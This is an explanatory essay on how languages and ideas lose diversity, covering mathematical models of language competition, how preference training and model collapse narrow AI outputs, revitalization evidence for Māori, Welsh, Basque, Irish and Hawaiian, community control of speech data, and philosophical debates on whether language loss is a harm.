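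Other researchers question how these models represent a speaker's choice of language. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021) objects that an exponent below 1 makes switching easier, so two languages survive only if people are loosely attached to the one they speak. Its model adds bilinguals' preference for one language and how easy the other is to learn. Ammosov, Efendiev and Grenoble (2025), in *Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling*, group people by the language they identify with, and in some of their simulations the numbers of speakers rise and fall in cycles.

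AI could affect several parts of these models:

| Part of the model | What AI might do | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Lower it by working well only in the dominant language, or raise it with good tools for the small one | The tipping point moves |
| Response to the number of speakers | Weaken it, if translation lets people deal with anyone in any language | Below an exponent of 1, both languages can survive |
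| Chance of keeping a first language | Raise it through tutors and speech tools | Stable bilingualism becomes more likely |
| Overall speed | Increase it, by exposing people to the dominant language at home | The outcome is the same but comes sooner |

The most obvious way AI could reduce diversity is by lowering the status of smaller languages, since chatbots and speech tools still work better in large ones. The effect of translation is harder to predict. It could spare Quechua speakers from having to learn Spanish, but it could also remove a Spanish-speaking nurse's reason to learn Quechua.

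### Why training can narrow an AI's answers

The norm in the writers' model could itself be broad or narrow, and that depends partly on how developers train the AI. A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In *preference training*, they then ask people to choose between pairs of answers, turn the choices into scores and adjust the model to produce high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps it from changing too much. In the standard form of this method, the ideal result is:

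new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / τ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to a request and 40% prefer answer B. The usual scoring method scores A higher than B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the power of 10, which is about 58. A model that gave each answer half the time before training would give A 98% of the time afterward.

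A random user's chance of getting the answer they prefer rises from 50% to about 60%, so the average user is better off, but the answer that 40% of people wanted has almost vanished. This happens even though people's preferences were measured correctly. A modest majority preference leads to nearly identical answers because the method is designed to raise scores, not to match the mix of answers to the mix of preferences.

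People's choices may add a further bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Even perfectly accurate scores would then be higher for conventional answers.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base version of the language model Qwen3-14B with a fine-tuned and preference-trained version. Each model answered 200 questions ten times, and the researchers grouped answers that shared many word pairs. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average, compared with 3.58 for the trained model. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the trained model.

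The difference is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the trained version had gone through both stages. The questions also came from a test of truthfulness, so answers may be consistent because they are correct. And a base model can phrase the same point in ten ways, which this method would count as ten groups.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) examines each training stage separately and disputes that preference training is the main cause of similar answers. Answers to open-ended questions had already become very similar after fine-tuning on examples, before preference training began. Requiring a particular answer format was enough to make answers similar, and base models also gave similar answers when researchers prompted them in certain ways. Later training may therefore bring out a uniformity that the base model learned from its data.

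Fine-tuning can also increase diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models start out less varied than the human text they should match and others more varied, and that fine-tuning can bring both closer to it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a finding that preference-trained models are more varied than others if one counts only high-quality answers. Training can clearly narrow a model's answers, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the task and what counts as a different answer.

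### AI that learns from AI

Narrow answers could become narrower through *model collapse*, the loss of rare forms when developers train new models on the output of earlier ones. Some of this loss happens by chance. Suppose a grammatical form appears on average once in 10,000 of a model's sentences, and developers train a new model on 10,000 of those sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the form. The new model would then be unlikely to produce it in training data for the next model. With a million sentences, the chance of missing the form is practically zero.

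Researchers have shown this effect in machines, as in the experiment where *présidentes* disappeared from French translations. The effect is strongest when machine output completely replaces human text. Later models can relearn a rare form if people keep using it and developers keep collecting their writing.

*Knowledge collapse* is a related worry about people. Thejaswi and colleagues describe research on how relying on AI for information could narrow the range of knowledge available to a society. This can happen even if nothing goes wrong with the model's training. For example, a library might still hold a book about an unusual way to store grain, but if everyone asks a chatbot and it always recommends the usual method, no one reads the book.

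AI output can also converge without any new training. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a text and another describe the picture. They then used the description as the text for the next picture. They started from 100 varied texts and ran each at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs of 100 steps each.

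One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal, passed through people reading in a library, and ended with an empty, luxurious room decorated in red. Across all the runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including lighthouses in storms, Gothic cathedrals and cities at night. More randomness made the changes at each step larger but produced much the same motifs. The pattern also appeared with other combinations of four image generators and four image describers.

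The number 12 is approximate, because the method behind it sorts any collection into groups. When Hintze and colleagues analysed each level of randomness separately, they got roughly 15 to 20 groups. The motifs are also not always permanent. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that some longer runs suddenly switched to a different generic motif after several hundred steps.

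*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes another loop of this kind, in which successive images were similar from about the second step. This shows that a run stabilizes quickly, but not that different runs converge on similar images. The evidence that many different starting points lead to a few common motifs comes from Hintze and colleagues.

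The experiment doesn't show that cultural stagnation is already happening, because no one looked at, chose or rejected any of the pictures. Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, takes it as a sign of such stagnation, but acknowledges that most people don't use AI this way and that captions lose detail whether a person or a machine writes them. When people pass on a story from memory, one after another, it also drifts towards what they find familiar. Hintze and colleagues mention such experiments but did not run a human chain on the same pictures, so it remains unclear how much more uniform the machines' output is than people's would be.

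The results apply to systems in which AI summarizes, illustrates and rewrites material many times before a person sees it, but less to an illustrator who asks for one picture, dislikes it and changes the request.

### When people and AI learn from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a feedback loop between an AI and its users. The AI learns what users believe and repeats it back to them. They become more confident in those beliefs, and this affects what the next version of the AI learns. *Lock-in* here means that one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. The evidence is a proof, a simulation with AI agents and an analysis of real conversations.

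In the proof, a group of users each try to estimate an unknown quantity. At every step, each user makes an imperfect measurement and consults the AI, which combines everyone's estimates. Users treat the AI as an independent source, but its answer already includes what they told it earlier, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their overconfident estimates.

Whether the group recovers depends on the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI. Trust is the weight given to another's belief, with 1 meaning full weight. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the right value. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong value, and new measurements can't correct it. With 100 users, this happens when trust is just above 0.1 on both sides.

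With millions of users, hardly any trust would be needed to meet the condition, which seems too strong. Qiu and colleagues reply that people give less weight to each individual as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from users could pull the group back towards the truth. The theorem concerns a quantity with a correct value, so it doesn't directly cover customs or moral views, where a group can converge without being wrong.

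For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with different opinions on a political or social question. The same model played an expert who saw all their opinions and gave them a combined view. After 200 rounds, the opinions had gathered near one end of the scale on each of the four questions. This shows the loop can make AI agents agree. But all the agents were copies of one model, and their instructions told them how far to trust the expert. Real people are also influenced by friends, newspapers and experiences that don't pass through the AI.

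The evidence from people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They picked out moral, political or religious concepts in the users' own messages and measured how closely related they were. Diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5.

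They then looked for abrupt changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. Abrupt changes are more informative than the overall trends because most other influences change gradually. For the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower diversity in all six versions of the analysis, but only two results were statistically significant.

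Even a real drop after an update wouldn't show that a loop caused it. A new version may refuse more political questions or become better at programming, and users may change their requests accordingly. Someone who stops discussing religion with a chatbot may still argue about it at home. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occur. They suggest a randomized trial in which a browser extension alters the chatbot's answers for some users but not others.

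## What has revived declining languages, and how was success measured?

In the models of language competition, a declining language recovers if its status rises or if enough new speakers learn it. *Revitalization*, organised work to get more people to speak a declining language or to use it more, usually attempts both to raise its status and to add speakers. The table uses census and survey figures to compare five programmes.

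| Language | Main method | People able to speak it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori (New Zealand) | Immersion preschools since 1982 and schools since 1985 | 213,849 in 2023, up 15% in five years | The main or joint main language at home for 6% of Māori adults in 2018 |
| Hawaiian | Immersion preschools since 1984 and state school classes since 1987 | No comparable count | About 18,600 people spoke it at home around 2011 |
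| Welsh | Welsh-medium schools, the first in 1939, and lessons for all pupils | 538,300 in 2021, down 4% in ten years | 446,800 daily speakers in 2025–26, in a different survey |
| Basque | Basque-medium schools with public support since the early 1980s | 30.6% of people over 15 in 2021, up from 22.3% in 1991 | 12.6% of street conversations in 2021, up from 10.8% in 1989 |
| Irish (Republic of Ireland) | Official status and school lessons since the 1920s | 1.87 million in 2022, up 6% in six years | 71,968 daily speakers outside education in 2022, down from 73,803 in 2016 |

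Irish has the most reported speakers but some of the lowest daily use. In the 2022 census, 40% of people said they could speak it, but more than half of those said they did not speak it well. About 624,000 people spoke it every day, about 552,000 of them only at school or college. Fewer than 4% of the people who can speak Irish use it daily outside education. Lessons have taught many people some Irish but made few of them daily speakers, though there might be even fewer without the lessons.

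Observers measure the use of Basque by walking through towns and noting the language of the conversations they hear, so the figures don't depend on what people say about themselves. Ability grew much faster than use, which is surprising because a conversation in Basque needs at least two speakers. If people talked in random pairs, raising the share of speakers from 22.3% to 30.6% would nearly double the share of all-Basque pairs, from 5.0% to 9.4%. Actual use is higher than random pairing would predict because Basque speakers tend to live near each other, but it grew by less than two percentage points. Many of the new speakers probably learned Basque at school in towns where their friends and families speak Spanish or French.

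Hawaiian started from a much lower point, with fewer than 50 child speakers in the early 1980s. Parents and teachers then founded preschools modelled on the Māori ones, which have also inspired other Indigenous peoples (Awarau, 2024, *The Māori saved their language from extinction. Here’s how*). The US Census Bureau asks which language people speak at home, so its figure leaves out pupils who speak Hawaiian only in class and can include families who use a little Hawaiian alongside English.

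Hebrew is the usual example of a language that returned after losing its first-language speakers, but its circumstances were exceptional. Many Jewish men already read it for prayer and study. Immigrants to Palestine in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries spoke different languages and needed a common one, and a new state later adopted Hebrew. Most declining languages instead compete with a dominant language that all their speakers already know.

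### Three generations of Māori speakers

In the 1970s, researchers interviewed 6,915 adults in Māori communities on New Zealand's North Island. *First and second language speakers in the revitalisation of te reo Māori* (Lane, 2024) reports that 44% were fluent first-language speakers. But fewer than 8% of households had a proficient or semi-proficient speaker in the youngest generation. The Spinoff's *Fifty years of fighting for te reo Māori*, a first-hand account of the survey, estimates that about 64,000 people spoke Māori fluently at the time and only 15,000 of them would still be alive in New Zealand by 2011.

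The survey helped prompt the *kōhanga reo* ("language nests"), preschools where adults speak only Māori to the children. Immersion primary schools followed. Whether they restored the language depends on the question asked. The table's first row comes from the 2013 census, and the others come from a 2018 government survey of 8,472 Māori adults.

| Share of Māori adults who | Aged 55 and over | Aged 35–54 | Aged 15–34 |
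|---|---|---|---|
| Say they could hold an everyday conversation in Māori | 32% | 23% | 21% |
| Learned Māori as a first language and still understand it | 16% | 12% | 21% |
| Speak it at least "fairly well" | 23% | 18% | 22% |

The census row shows a decline that has nearly levelled off, while the first-language row shows a recovery, with much higher figures for the youngest adults than for their grandparents' generation. On the proficiency measure, young people have roughly caught up with older people.

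People do not always speak a first language well. About 80% of the people who learned Māori as a first language had at least one other first language, usually English. Some 10,000 to 15,000 of them could say no more than a few words or phrases in Māori by adulthood. The first-language figures are therefore good evidence that more children are hearing Māori early in life, but weaker evidence that they will speak it to their own children.

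The census asks in which languages people could "have a conversation about a lot of everyday things", and respondents disagree about how much ability that takes. *Contrasting statistical indicators of Māori language revitalization* (Lane, 2020) reports that two or three months after the 2001 census, officials sent fluent Māori speakers to repeat the question in interviews with people who had said they could do this in Māori. This time, 47% of those people said they could not.

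People's answers also change over time. Of those who said in 2018 that they could converse in Māori, only 56% had said so in 2013. Almost as many people had switched from yes to no as from no to yes, so the total hardly changed. The statistics agency rated the data quality as poor. When officials developed a more detailed question for the 2001 survey, they found that native speakers tended to underrate their ability, often out of modesty, while learners tended to overrate theirs. The reported number of speakers could therefore stay level even if confident beginners were replacing fluent elders.

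### Why two Welsh surveys disagree

The Welsh census counted 582,400 speakers in 2001, 562,000 in 2011 and 538,300 in 2021. The Annual Population Survey, a large household survey, estimated about 884,000 around the time of the 2021 census, as the Welsh Government's *Chief Statistician's update* (2022) acknowledges. The survey had always given higher figures, but now it also showed growth over the decade in which the census showed decline.

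To find out why, government statisticians linked the answers of 5,380 people who took part in both the census and the Labour Force Survey, which supplies the household survey's data. The Welsh Government published the results in 2023.

| | Can speak Welsh in the survey | Cannot speak Welsh in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Can speak Welsh in the census | 19.2% | 1.9% |
| Cannot speak Welsh in the census | 10.9% | 68.1% |

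More than a third of the people recorded as Welsh speakers in the survey were not recorded as speakers in the census. Nearly all of the gap in this group therefore comes from people answering the two differently, or from relatives answering differently for them. Differences in who takes part may add to the gap nationally.

Most of the people who gave conflicting answers seem to be occasional speakers. Of those recorded as Welsh speakers in both sources, 68.6% spoke it every day, compared with 24.8% of those recorded as speakers only in the survey. Agreement was highest in the north-west, where Welsh is common in daily life, and lowest in the south-east. It was also low for children, whose parents or other adults answer for them. A parent who hears a child sing in Welsh may tell an interviewer that the child speaks it, then answer no on a form a few months later.

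The way people respond also affects the results. The census is a compulsory form that households fill in themselves, while the survey is voluntary and uses interviewers. Before 2020, people were more likely to say they spoke Welsh in a telephone interview than face to face. The survey switched entirely to the telephone in March 2020 and brought back some face-to-face interviews in autumn 2023, so these changes may explain part of the recent rise and fall in its estimates of Welsh speakers.

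An invented example shows how two honestly conducted surveys can find opposite trends. Suppose a town has 20 fluent Welsh speakers and 20 people who learned some Welsh at school. On the census form, all the fluent speakers and a quarter of the learners say they can speak it, which makes 25. In an interview survey, all the fluent speakers and three-quarters of the learners say they can, which makes 35. Ten years later there are 18 fluent speakers and 26 learners, so the census figure falls to 24.5 and the interview figure rises to 37.5. Fluent speakers have died or moved away while schools have produced more learners, and the gain in learners outweighs the loss only in the interview survey, which counts more of them.

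The question about daily use is probably more dependable than the one about ability to speak Welsh. More than four in five people who said in the survey that they spoke Welsh daily were also recorded as speakers in the census. In the year to March 2026, 14.5% of people said they spoke Welsh daily and 27.3% said they could speak it, according to the Welsh Government's *Welsh language data from the Annual Population Survey*. Ireland's census already includes a question about use, and a politician quoted in the BBC's *Welsh language data deemed misleading by statistician* wants Wales to do the same.

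The most worrying recent figure is the share of 3- to 15-year-olds who could speak Welsh, which fell from 59% in March 2019 to 48% in June 2026. *Cau el percentatge de nens que saben gal·lès* (Diari de la Llengua, 2026) reports this fall using data from the household survey. Telephone interviews don't easily explain it, because more people tend to say they can speak Welsh when interviewed by phone. However, the size of the fall is uncertain because samples have shrunk and regulators have suspended the survey's status as an accredited statistic.

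The Welsh Government uses the census to measure progress toward its target of a million speakers by 2050. Its draft strategy, *Miliwn a Mwy*, published on December 1, also proposes that at least half of Year 1 pupils, aged five and six, attend Welsh-medium schools by 2050. An accompanying code for describing people's ability in Welsh could eventually replace a yes-or-no answer with a more informative measure. Adults are also learning Welsh. The National Centre for Learning Welsh's *Latest data shows record number learning Welsh* (2026) reports that 20,445 people completed its courses in 2024–25, up 61% in seven years, though completing a course doesn't necessarily make someone a new speaker.

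### Two forecasts for Māori

*Kia Kaua Te Reo E Rite Ki Te Moa, Ka Ngaro* (Barrett-Walker, Plank and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model for predicting whether a language will recover. The model groups people by how well they speak the language and uses estimates of how quickly they move between groups to project whether proficient speakers will become more or less common. It predicted from Welsh data that Welsh would thrive in the long term. A version that treats Māori people as a separate population within New Zealand predicted from census data that the Māori language would eventually become extinct if learning rates stayed the same.

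A language lasts only if each generation of speakers at least replaces itself. In a much simpler model than theirs, suppose that every 100 speakers raise 60 children in the language and teach it to 30 other people before they die. The next generation has 90 speakers, the one after has 81, and the language slowly disappears. If they teach 50 people instead of 30, the number of speakers grows from 100 to 110 to 121. Small differences in learning rates can therefore decide whether a language survives, and small errors in measuring those rates can reverse the forecast.

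Meeting the government's 2040 targets for the Māori language would require higher learning rates than Wales had achieved, according to RNZ's *Te reo Māori language at threat of extinction* (2020). The study it covered found that adults were learning Māori fairly well but school-age learning lagged behind. Michael Plank, one of the researchers, advised concentrating scarce teachers on Māori learners first and including the wider population once the language reached critical mass. One likely reason for this advice is that learners who live near each other have someone to talk to. Māori language experts quoted in Waatea News' *Effort needed to maintain reo revival* (2020) thought the study's forecast was too pessimistic.

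The next census seemed to prove them right. Waatea News' *15% reo speaker rise done over generations* (2024) reports that the number of speakers rose from 185,955 in 2018 to 213,849 in 2023. But the model's warning was about decline within the Māori population, and *State of Te Reo Māori* notes that the share of Māori people who speak the language has been falling. The number of speakers can rise while that share falls because the Māori population has been growing quickly.

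For this reason, the data expert Kirikowhai Mikaere, quoted by RNZ (2024), recommends looking at the number rather than the share. Mikaere also urges caution because the census changed its methods between 2013 and 2023. The number matters for finding teachers and filling classrooms, while the share is a better guide to whether two Māori strangers can expect to speak Māori together.

Miller (2024), in *Saved from extinction?*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a newer model. Miller generated many possible trajectories, kept those that best matched past data, and extended them into the future. The data included survey results showing that the share of all New Zealanders who speak Māori at least fairly well rose from 6.1% in 2018 to 7.9% in 2021, and a 93% rise in university-level enrolments over ten years. Miller thinks Māori could reach a million speakers by 2040 if the government and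 communities commit more to it, but government policy at the time was moving in the opposite direction.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the goal of a million speakers counts people of any background and any level of proficiency. Victoria University of Wellington's *A 2040 vision for te reo Māori* (2025) describes the goal as a million people with a basic level of Māori. New Zealand could reach that number through office workers who can introduce themselves in Māori, even while the share of Māori families who speak it at home declines. Miller is still working on the question.

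Neither forecast has had a fair test yet. The 2021 census in Wales counted fewer Welsh speakers than the previous one, though the model predicted that Welsh would thrive. A single census can't refute a long-term prediction, however, and both models rely on self-reported language ability, with all its problems.

### How strong is the evidence that programmes work?

Immersion education is the most plausible cause of the Māori recovery. Among adults aged 15 to 34 in 2018, 58% of those with Māori as a first language had attended a language nest, compared with 14% of the others. The rise in first-language speakers also appears in the generation born after the nests opened.

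But parents who choose a language nest are often those who already speak Māori or care most about it, and some of their children would have learned it anyway. About half of the young first-language speakers said they had learned it both at home and in immersion education. Roughly a fifth had learned it at home but not in immersion, and another fifth in immersion but not at home. Lane argues that earlier research gave schools too much credit and families too little. The figures can't show how many parents spoke Māori at home *because* their child attended a nest.

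The global comparison by Bromham and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it put weak and strong education policies in one category. Reviews of revitalization programmes provide little evidence about cause. For the largest international survey of these programmes, published in 2019, Gabriela Pérez Báez and colleagues asked the people who run them about their aims, activities and needs. The survey did not compare the children of participating families with those of similar families who did not take part.

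Researchers could get better evidence by following children who applied to immersion schools that admit pupils by lottery, both those who got in and those who did not. Wales could compare districts where Welsh-medium schools open early in its planned expansion with similar districts where they open later. The outcome to measure is which language the pupils speak to their own children, so these studies would take decades. In New Zealand, research on that outcome could begin immediately, because the first children to attend a language nest are now in their forties.

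Keeping children in the programmes is also difficult. In New Zealand, 4.9% of children in early childhood education are in Māori-medium settings, compared with 1.7% of secondary students, according to *State of Te Reo Māori*. Some of this gap could exist because fewer of the current secondary students started in Māori-medium education, but many pupils probably move to English-medium schools just as they begin to choose which language to use with friends.

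### AI built by and for a community

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings of elders that nobody could search. To build its own speech recognition, it needed people to read Māori sentences aloud. In 2018 it ran a competition between community groups, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that an early version transcribed Māori with 86% accuracy. The chip company Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku used, reported 92% in 2024.

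Te Hiku's most impressive result may be how quickly it collected transcribed speech. Most developers of AI for small languages struggle to find any, but Te Hiku got it from people who trusted the station. The tool is accurate enough to help make an archive accessible, so that learners can hear how earlier generations spoke, but its accuracy doesn't measure whether anyone speaks more Māori as a result.

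Onkwawenna Kentyohkwa, an adult immersion school for Kanyen'kéha (Mohawk), worked with the National Research Council of Canada on a digital tool that builds verb forms. Students wanted to hear the forms, but there were far too many for one speaker to record. In 2022, Aidan Pine and colleagues described building synthetic voices for Kanyen'kéha and two other Indigenous languages, Gitksan and SENĆOŦEN. In a preliminary test on English, one method trained on an hour of speech sounded about as natural as an older method trained on ten. That makes synthetic voices practical for languages with very few recordings, but the researchers left the voices' effect on learning for later studies.

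Both projects used AI to support something people were already doing, whether listening to elders or practising verbs in class. In AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026), Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist from Mexico, calls it a mistake to believe that a language revives once an AI system has learned it. This belief draws attention away from language planning and transmission between generations, which sustain a language.

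### Who should decide?

Te Hiku keeps control of its recordings. It publishes some of its work under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires permission for use and aims to ensure that Māori benefit. Without this control, a company could take recordings that people gave for free, train a model on them and sell the product back to their community. Recordings can also include genealogies and sacred stories that are not meant for everyone, and an outside developer may not know which material is restricted. It may also release a tool that speaks the language badly.

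Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk linguist from Oaxaca, thinks communities should decide whether they want AI for Indigenous languages at all before taking up the usual question of how to build it. AI uses water, energy and minerals, some of which come from Indigenous land. Aguilar Gil also points out that states and companies often support storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for hospitals and courts, which gives an appearance of inclusion without the rights that speakers need.

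Aguilar Gil objects to an economic system in which speakers supply the language and companies own the result, not to technology itself. In a column in *El País* in October 2026, Aguilar Gil wrote that if digital tools were collective goods with fair access for everyone, nobody would dispute that Indigenous languages belong in AI. Aguilar Gil proposes *tequiología*, a way of developing technology based on *tequio*, the shared unpaid labour that villages in Oaxaca use for common projects, but leaves open how to do this without refusing every imperfect tool.

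Some communities have begun the discussion Aguilar Gil asks for. In May 2026, the network Rising Voices brought together fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol, three Mayan languages of southern Mexico, to discuss whether and how they wanted to engage with AI.

Supporters of open data also have a serious case. Few small communities have their own engineers, but a public dataset lets a student or volunteer on another continent build a keyboard or dictionary for them. Outsiders can also check open data for errors. If every group negotiates separate permissions, speakers of the smallest languages may wait longest for tools, and their children will use a chatbot in Spanish or English in the meantime.

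For larger languages, restrictions may also come too late. Karaitiana Taiuru, a specialist in Māori data, says in Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o te Reo Māori* (2025) that corporations already have the Māori language. Taiuru adds that no one person can own a language and that "it's not a property right". But a community can reasonably claim control over a particular set of recordings without claiming to own the language. Taiuru wants sensitive material handled with care and hopes for virtual-reality teachers.

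Publishing recordings is much harder to reverse than waiting, because a family can't take back a grandmother's stories once a company has trained a model on them. If the last fluent speakers are in their eighties, there is a reason to record them soon, but the community can decide afterwards who may use the recordings.

It is often unclear who speaks for the community. A council of elders may want to keep recordings private, while young speakers in the city want a translation app. Communities that already have assemblies or language authorities are better placed to settle such disagreements than those whose speakers are scattered across several countries. Te Hiku could ask its listeners for recordings because they already knew the organization.

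## When is the loss of diversity a harm?

Parents who stop passing on a language often have good reasons, yet their grandchildren may wish they had kept it. In 1992 and 1993, linguists argued about how to judge such decisions in *Language*, the journal of the Linguistic Society of America.

### The dispute among linguists

Hale, Krauss and colleagues (1992), in *Endangered Languages*, presented language loss as a disaster for all humanity. Michael Krauss expected the coming century to bring "either the death or the doom" of 90% of languages. His forecast is far bleaker than Bromham and colleagues' projection for 2100, partly because he counted a language as safe only if it had state support or at least about 100,000 speakers. Neko is in danger by that standard, although its 650 speakers are passing it on. Krauss also asked why people should mourn Eyak, an Alaskan language with two elderly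 speakers, any less than the panda.

Ken Hale described the loss of Damin, a special vocabulary used by initiated men among the Lardil of Mornington Island in northern Australia. It kept Lardil grammar but replaced the ordinary words with fewer than 200 very general ones. One word meant "I", "we" or any other group that included the speaker, and another meant everyone else. In principle, a novice could learn Damin in a day and then express almost any idea. After a mission banned initiation, young men stopped learning it, and the last fluent user died some years before Hale wrote.

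In *Another view of endangered languages*, Ladefoged (1992) objected that many responsible linguists disagreed with these essays. Tanzania was promoting Swahili to unite the country and saw tribalism as a threat, so it could be irresponsible to do anything that seemed to help preserve tribal divisions. Ladefoged also described a speaker of Dahalo, a dying language of Kenya, who seemed pleased that his sons had gone to school and spoke only Swahili. This example shows a weakness in the comparison with pandas, because when a species disappears its members are dead, but people who change their language live on and may be better off.

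Nancy Dorian, who had studied Gaelic-speaking fishing families in the Scottish Highlands, replied in 1993 that one generation's satisfaction doesn't settle the matter. Some of the youngest people in those families had begun to reproach their elders for not passing on Gaelic. The harm from the parents' choice fell partly on their descendants.

*Tanzania and Kenya* (Mous, 2022) describes how the Yaaku of Kenya also came to regret a language shift. They were hunter-gatherers who adopted the language of their powerful neighbours, the Maasai, and hoped to become Maasai, but the Maasai never accepted them as equals. When Maasai power declined and land rights came up for debate, the Yaaku had new reasons to be a distinct people, including a possible claim to their forest. By then, Mous could find only four elderly people who were more or less fluent in Yaaku.

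Such regret is real but incomplete evidence of harm. Descendants who miss a language may still value the schooling and jobs that came with the new one, and those who don't miss it have little reason to say so. Many families could also have kept both languages. Mous argues that Swahili is now so secure that Tanzania's other 120 or so languages pose no threat to unity, and cites research that links trust to whether people can communicate, whatever their mother tongues. Ladefoged's argument therefore supports teaching everyone Swahili, but gives little reason to stop speaking another language at home. Still, families don't automatically keep both. Filipović and Pütz report that Swahili, rather than English, is now the major threat to Tanzania's smaller languages.

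### What states owe to speakers of small languages

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka argues from individual freedom that speakers can have a claim to public support for their language. To be free, people need a range of options for how to live, and they understand those options through the language and institutions of their culture. A state must choose languages for its schools and courts, and its choice usually secures the majority's culture without any sacrifice by the majority. Minorities may therefore need language rights or self-government to make their own cultures as secure.

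Jeremy Waldron, another philosopher, objected that people can build good lives from a mixture of cultures. Kymlicka's argument might then show only that everyone needs access to *some* culture. Kymlicka replies that changing cultures is possible but such a burden that nobody should have to do it to be treated equally. That reply is convincing for Catalan or Welsh speakers, who have schools and media of their own, but less so for 200 scattered speakers whose language no longer gives them access to many options.

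In *Equal Recognition* (2014), Alan Patten considers whether a state treats its citizens' languages fairly, regardless of which ones survive. One way to treat them fairly is to support each language in proportion to its number of speakers. If a fifth of a town speaks the smaller language, a fifth of the library's budget would go to books in that language. The language might still decline, but its speakers would have had a fair chance to keep it. But a textbook costs about as much to write for 300 speakers as for 3 million, so proportional support would do little for the smallest languages. A state may owe those languages more if it once suppressed them.

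Philippe Van Parijs, in *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), welcomes the spread of English as a common language because it lets ordinary people, not just elites, argue and organize across borders. The book also argues that a common language keeps spreading because people in a mixed group tend to choose the language that its weakest speaker knows best. If a Finn who knows English but no Dutch joins nine Dutch colleagues, all ten will probably speak English. Each meeting like this gives everyone another reason to learn English and the Finn less reason to learn Dutch.

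Van Parijs thinks a common language is unfair to people who have to learn it, since native speakers benefit without the effort. He therefore argues that native speakers should share the cost of learning it. He also argues that each language community should be able to make its language the public one in its own territory, so that each language has equal dignity. This would protect Dutch in Flanders, but having one public language also puts pressure on the smaller languages in a territory.

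### When other people set the price

A family that gives up its language usually makes a choice, but other people determine much of what each option costs.

| Why parents speak the national language to their children | How free the choice is |
|---|---|
| The school beats children who speak the old language | Coerced |
| The state could afford schools and clinics in both languages but provides them in only one | A real choice on unfair terms |
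| Most jobs require the larger language because most customers speak it | Free but costly, unless past injustice made the other language small |
| The parents prefer it and would do so even with equal services | Free |

In *What Have Pride and Prestige Got to Do with It?*, Mufwene argues that language shift is mainly an adaptation to economic conditions. Native Americans increasingly needed English for jobs that their reservations didn't offer, and maintaining a second language that brought few economic advantages became a burden. On this view, the same process had already ended the everyday use of Dutch and several other European languages in the United States.

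This explains why language shift can be sensible for a family, but it doesn't show that the conditions were fair. Many Native Americans lived on reservations with few jobs because the United States had taken their land. Dutch settlers faced the same economic pressure, but their land hadn't been taken, and their language was still spoken in the Netherlands. Two families can therefore make the same reasonable decision even though only one has suffered an injustice.

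A useful test is whether the parents would still switch languages if comparable services were available in both. If they wouldn't, one remedy is to improve the services, which respects parents' judgement more than telling them what to speak. The test has limits because nobody can directly observe what parents would do under those conditions. Each family that switches also makes the language less useful to those who still speak it, much like the conformity externality among writers.

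AI companies also affect these burdens when they decide which languages to support. A private company may not owe speakers of every language equal service, but a state takes on more responsibility if it replaces clerks with a chatbot that works well only in the national language.

### Knowledge, resilience and health

Some arguments for diversity are about its usefulness to people outside the community. Hale points out that if English were the only language, linguists would know far less about what is possible in grammar. Hopi speakers, for example, can indicate exactly two of something by combining a "more than one" form in one part of the sentence with a "not many" form of the verb. Small languages can also contain unique medicinal knowledge.

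Davis (2026), in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*, replies that science needs a careful record of a language, which costs much less than sustaining a community of speakers. Under the scientific argument, languages with unusual features would also take priority over those whose communities care most about them. Davis also doubts that each language contains a unique view of the world. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and in one experiment Russian speakers distinguished shades across that boundary 124 milliseconds faster. The effect is real but very small. However, recordings of Damin can't replace what later generations of Lardil might have done with it.

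The resilience argument extends the worry about crop monocultures to ways of life. Suppose ten villages store grain by methods that each fail one year in ten. If all ten use the same method and it fails everywhere at once, they all go hungry about once a decade. If they use different methods that fail independently, the average loss is the same, but the other villages can usually help the one whose grain spoils. A shared method is still better if it almost never fails. The protection comes from varied methods, so the villages would still have it if they all spoke one language. Whole peoples have changed their language and survived, which counts against the claim that humanity needs linguistic diversity to survive.

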